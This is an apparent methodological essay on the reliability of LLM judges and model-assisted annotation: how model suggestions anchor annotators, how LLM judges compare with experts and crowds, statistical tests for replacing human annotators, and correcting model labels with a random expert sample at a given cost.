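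GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 score rose only because the reference labels had moved towards them. A researcher who builds a benchmark this way scores the model partly against its own suggestions. The shift also affects research findings. "Basing decisions on data" was the least common of the three intrinsic motives for vaccination decisions when annotators worked without suggestions, but it tied for second when they had them.

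A majority vote gives little protection against a model's errors when every annotator has seen the model's suggestion. Suppose the model suggests a wrong label that nine out of ten people would reject if they worked alone. A majority of five would accept it about 1% of the time. If each person instead adopts the suggestion half the time without thinking and otherwise judges as before, each has a 55% chance of accepting it, and the majority accepts it 59% of the time. Shared suggestions also raise agreement between annotators, so a higher kappa among assisted annotators is not evidence of better labels.

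The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 labels to consider, workers may have overlooked some that applied, and the suggestions may have reminded them. The majority labels from unassisted workers are also a doubtful standard, because agreement among those workers was only low to moderate. Scoring GPT-4 against labels made with another model's suggestions could help separate reminding from copying. If the suggestions mainly remind workers, GPT-4's score should rise almost as much with those labels as with labels made using its own suggestions.

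Domain experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but the experiment did not include any experts. Until someone tests this, researchers who want reference labels for scoring a model should have annotators finish labeling before seeing any of its output. Suggestions are less of a problem when the labels serve another purpose and annotators label a random part of the sample without them, so that researchers can measure how much the suggestions shift the labels.

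### A judge compared with psychologists and dietitians

An automated judge replaces the human annotator entirely. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested one on questions that require professional knowledge. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field. GPT-4, a common judge at the time, and ten lay people per field, recruited through Prolific, compared the same pairs of answers.

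| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the agreement rates are less certain than they look. Every percentage for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that the researchers compared it with each group's combined choice on 25 questions per field. If so, the expert role improved agreement by only one question in each field. Across both fields, GPT-4 would have matched lay people on 40 of 50 questions and experts on 31, a difference that is barely statistically significant.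 The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, which would be hard to get from 50 questions unless the test counted each person's answers separately.

If GPT-4 was compared with the experts' combined choice, the experts' 72% and 75% are too low a benchmark. Two people who each pick the better answer 83% of the time, with independent errors, agree with each other 72% of the time, but each matches a large panel's majority about 83% of the time. Under those assumptions, the gap between GPT-4 and a typical psychologist would be over 20 percentage points, not 12.

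The written reasons show what the disagreements were about. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. Others preferred short answers, since a long list of symptoms might worry an anxious reader. GPT-4's explanations tended to equate clarity with detail and often missed harmful advice. However, GPT-4 wrote each explanation after making its choice, so the explanation may not describe how it chose.

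The judge and the experts also had no shared rule for what "better overall" meant. Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same codebook as their physicians, and on correctness and relevance the model agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. The studies cover different fields and models, so the codebook may not explain the difference in results. But that difference fits the earlier evidence that annotators of all kinds agree more when they work as coders.

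### A judge compared with the average worker

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used a newer judge, OpenAI's o3, to score whether chatbots support their users' ability to run their own lives. One test checks whether a chatbot leaves an important decision to the user, and another whether it helps a student think instead of giving the answer. The judge starts each reply at ten points and deducts some for each listed fault it finds. To check the judge, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers score 900 replies, with about five workers per reply.

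Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average score, and 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the other workers. Sturgeon and colleagues see this as support for o3's quality as a judge relative to crowdworkers.

As with Kumar's communication experts, agreement with an average is higher than agreement with another individual. If we treat alpha as a correlation, 0.320 with an average of four others implies that two of these workers would agree at only about 0.20. Sturgeon and colleagues compared both the judge and the workers with an average, which avoided a misleading comparison between the judge's 0.583 and that lower figure.

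Their comparison is also uneven because researchers who use a crowd rely on its average, not on one worker. By the same rough calculation, o3 predicted the crowd's opinion about as well as the average of six other workers would. This is a good result for a judge that costs far less than six people, but it does not show that o3 predicts better than a large crowd.

It also doesn't show who was right when o3 and the crowd differed. Sturgeon and colleagues inspected some of these cases and tended to agree with o3. They had written the scoring rules, so their opinion is decent evidence that o3 applied the rules as intended, but not that the rules describe what helps users. They recommend bringing in people with relevant training, such as teachers for the test about learning.

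### Crowdworkers who use a model themselves

Researchers who compare models with crowds assume that the crowd's labels come from people. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in a task summarising medical abstracts had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystrokes and on a classifier that detects generated text.

That figure is dated, and it comes from a writing task, where a model can save a worker far more effort than it can in clicking a label. Researchers can't use it to estimate how many workers consult a model in a labelling task in 2026. Workers are probably most tempted to do so when they have to read long texts or justify their answers in writing, as they did in the HumanAgencyBench study.

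Even moderate copying would distort a comparison. Suppose a quarter of Szymanski's lay participants had pasted the questions into a chatbot that always made the same choice as GPT-4, the judge. The others would then have needed to agree with GPT-4 only 73% of the time to produce the reported 80%, and 73% is much closer to the experts' figures. There is no evidence that this happened, but agreement between a crowd and a judge can't rule it out, because copying raises agreement.

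Attention checks offer limited protection against annotators using models, because a current model can follow an instruction to select a particular option. Recording keystrokes, pasted text and time per item helps more with written answers than with clicks. For a small set of reference labels, it is safest to have people work in a supervised setting.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge is good enough to replace people on a given task. None of the figures so far can settle that question. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

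1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare the label from this annotator and the label from the model with the labels of the remaining annotators. For categories, the measure of closeness is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label.
3. Calculate how often the model was at least as close as the annotator, and how often the annotator was at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
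4. Test whether the model's share exceeds the annotator's share minus a margin, called ε. The margin allows for the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

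In an invented example, three clinicians and a model label 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Clinician A and the model are each compared with the other two clinicians. They are equally close to those two on 72 replies, A is closer on 18, and the model is closer on 10. The model is therefore at least as close as A on 82% of replies, and A is at least as close as the model on 90%. The model is 8 percentage points behind, but the margin for experts is 20 points, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the results for B and C are similar, the model passes, even though it did worse than each clinician on nearly two-thirds of the replies where one was closer than the other. It would fail with the smaller margin for crowdworkers.

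The wider margin for experts makes financial sense because experts cost more. It is harder to defend for safety labels, where projects usually hire experts because mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for high-stakes uses, requiring the model to beat more than half of the annotators, but a smaller margin would address the problem more directly.

Rare labels cause a worse problem. Suppose only 5 of the 100 replies are unsafe and all three clinicians spot every one. A model that labels every reply safe loses to each clinician on 5 replies and ties on 95. It passes the test, even with the margin for crowdworkers, despite missing every unsafe reply. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels. Researchers who annotate dangerous replies should use it or test the model on a sample with many more unsafe replies.

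Even without rare labels, the test measures success by closeness to the other annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority's label, or the mean score on a numerical scale. A model that shares the annotators' mistake will therefore do better on the test than one that correctly departs from it.

#### Ratings of emotional support

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models from 2024. In one dataset, four experts rated the emotional support that models gave to queer young people. With a margin of 0.2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four experts and passed, while the other four models failed.

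This overall pass hid large differences between the ten aspects of support that the ratings covered. Every model did well on sensitivity, one or two models passed on five other aspects, and all failed on the remaining four, which included completeness. A researcher interested in one aspect therefore has to test models on that aspect. With a margin of 0.1, the best model failed on this dataset no matter how many items the test included.

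The prompt also affected results unpredictably. In repeated tests with three experts and 100 items, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate from 0.02 to 0.61. The same kind of addition lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and question that was tested.

#### Crowds in which nobody labels everything

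The test compares the model with particular people, so each person has to label a good number of items, but crowdworkers often label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) solves this by replacing individual labels instead of people. It draws three human labels for every item, swaps one at random for the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The model passes if the swap very probably raises disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

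Because alpha corrects for chance, this version detects the model that labels every reply safe. In the example with 5 unsafe replies, alpha would fall from 1 to 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting techniques for each combination. Trying five techniques gives a model five chances to pass, so a researcher should choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

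Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little common judgement for a model to preserve. That would exclude most of the scales on which Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed. A model can also pass when its labels don't match the judgements of a minority of annotators, because the swapped label comes from the whole pool. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group of annotators where group membership is known.

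### How the choice of model changes a conclusion

Researchers usually collect labels to answer a question, such as whether one chatbot flatters users more than another or whether replies differ between topics. A model judge with high overall accuracy can still get such a comparison wrong if it makes more errors on one chatbot or topic than on another.

Suppose chatbot A endorses users' blame of others in 20% of its replies and chatbot B in 15%. The judge misses 40% of A's endorsements, which are worded formally, and 10% of B's, which are blunt. The measured rates are then 12% for A and 13.5% for B, which reverses the order. Labeling more replies would make the wrong order look more certain without correcting it.

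Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science datasets, nearly all with texts written by people, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. With the resulting 13 million labels, they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted an error when the model's labels showed a difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed it.

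The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Missed differences were the most common error. Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% to 77% on average.

The term "LLM hacking" covers honest choices of model and prompt as well as deliberate manipulation. A researcher who wanted a particular result could try different combinations of model and prompt until one produced it. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and at least one reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. These figures include very small models, which few researchers would choose, but a reader might not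 notice if one did.

Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in errors. This is consistent with the finding that a few rewordings can produce almost any result, because a change that makes little difference on average can still move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04, and a researcher who tries many wordings can report the one that gives the desired result. Closeness to the significance threshold was the strongest predictor of errors, with error rates approaching 70% when the p-value was near 0.05. The nature of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation, and the model's accuracy on it for 8%.

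Baumann and colleagues calculated the 31% by treating the human result as correct, but that result is also an estimate from a limited sample. If a second team of people had labelled the same texts, some results near the threshold would have changed too, so the 31% does not measure the extra error from using a model instead of people. A comparison between two human teams would show how much of it is specific to models. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the models had an easier task than they would in practice.

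Researchers who choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and publish that choice, can't deliberately pick the ones that give the result they want. Reporting the result under several reasonable choices of model and prompt shows readers how much it depends on them. Neither step corrects an error that all the models make.

### Correcting a model with a random expert sample

A model's labels can be useful even when they are biased, provided that experts label a random sample of the same kind of text. The sample shows how far the model is off on average, and the researcher subtracts the error:

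corrected rate = mean model label + mean of (expert label − model label)

Suppose a model labels 10,000 chatbot replies and finds a behaviour in 30% of them. An expert labels another 400 replies, drawn at random from the same source, and finds it in 25%. The model labels these 400 too and also arrives at 30%. The corrected rate is

0.30 + (0.25 − 0.30) = 0.25

This is the rate the expert had found without the model. The model's labels help when the small sample is slightly unrepresentative, because the large set of labels partly corrects for chance error in the sample. If the model had found the behaviour in 32% of the 400 replies, the sample would probably contain too many positive cases, and the corrected rate would be 0.30 + (0.25 − 0.32) = 0.23.

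How much it helps depends on how often the expert and the model disagree. The variance of the corrected rate is

V(model) / 10,000 + V(expert − model) / 400

Here V(model) is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If the expert and the model disagree on 15% of replies, V(expert − model) is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. With expert labels alone, the variance would be 0.25 × 0.75 / 400. The table compares the results and gives the number of expert labels needed to match each one's precision without a model.

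| Method | Model yes, expert no | Expert yes, model no | 95% margin of error | Worth in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 expert labels alone | | | ±4.2 points | 400 |
| Corrected, 15% disagreement | 40 replies | 20 replies | ±3.9 points | about 480 |
| Corrected, 6% disagreement | 22 replies | 2 replies | ±2.5 points | about 1,140 |

At 15% disagreement, 10,000 model labels are worth about 80 expert labels. Above about 18%, the simple correction is less precise than the expert labels alone, but a researcher can avoid that loss by giving the model's labels less weight.

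Without the correction, the model's 30% has a margin of error of only ±0.9 points, but it is five points off. Measured by average squared error, the estimate from the model's 10,000 labels is about as accurate as one from 74 expert labels. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern. With just 100 human labels and no model, researchers would have reported a false difference in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction.

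The correction methods that Baumann and colleagues tested brought false positives down to the intended level, but they also raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. In the example, if the two chatbots really differ by five points and each corrected rate has a margin of ±3.9 points, a study would miss the difference more than half of the time. Without correction, the study would find a significant difference almost every time if the judge's errors were the same for both chatbots, but it would do the same if the judge's errors had created the difference.

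The expert sample has to be random, or the researcher has to know each reply's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. Sending experts only the replies on which several models disagree is a good way to find ambiguous cases, as the political studies showed, but a correction based on those replies would exaggerate the model's error. Any mistakes the expert makes also remain in the corrected rate. If another psychiatrist would have found the behaviour in 35% of the replies, the corrected rate is still a precise estimate only of the rate the first psychiatrist would find by labelling every reply.

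### What a fixed budget buys

Published pay rates from 2024 and 2025 give a rough idea of the costs. Bologna's physicians earned 25 dollars an hour and took 239 seconds to rate a whole answer, so each rating cost about 1.66 dollars. Szymanski and colleagues paid lay people an average of 12 dollars an hour, which would come to 80 cents per rating at the same speed. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label just over 75,000 texts for less than 500 dollars, or about 0.7 cents each. These figures exclude platform fees, recruitment and training, and long conversations cost more to label.

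At these rates, the 400 expert labels in the example cost about 665 dollars and the model's 10,400 labels about 70 dollars. The table shows what the total of 735 dollars would buy if spent in other ways.

| Use of 735 dollars | Replies labelled by people | Worth in expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | 440 | 440 |
| Physicians and a model, 15% disagreement | 400 | 480 |
| Physicians and a model, 6% disagreement | 400 | 1,140 |
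| Lay people only, no bias | 920 | 920 |
| Lay people only, five points too high | 920 | about 70 |

With 15% disagreement, using the model increases the value of the budget by less than a tenth compared with spending it all on physicians, which may not justify the extra work. With 6% disagreement, the value more than doubles.

The row for unbiased lay people is too optimistic for most tasks. Careless mistakes don't cancel out when a label is uncommon. If the true rate is 25% and workers get one reply in ten wrong at random, they will mark 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% as positive, which alone produces the five-point bias in the last row. Taking a majority vote among several workers would reduce the bias, but using three workers per reply would cut the number of replies to about 300. A researcher can also correct the crowd's labels with an expert sample, as with a model's labels.

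The model is more attractive when experts cost more. The psychologists and dietitians in Szymanski's study received a $75 gift card for 25 comparisons, or $3 per comparison, including two further questions and written reasons. At that rate, the $70 the model cost would buy only 23 more expert labels, compared with 42 at the physicians' rate.

A researcher doesn't know the rate of disagreement in advance, but a pilot can show whether a model is worth adding. With 100 expert labels, an observed disagreement of 6% has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 12%, so the model would almost certainly help. An observed 15% has an interval from about 9% to 23%, so the simple correction might or might not gain anything. The pilot labels can count towards the 400 if the researcher drew them at random and doesn't change the prompt afterwards.
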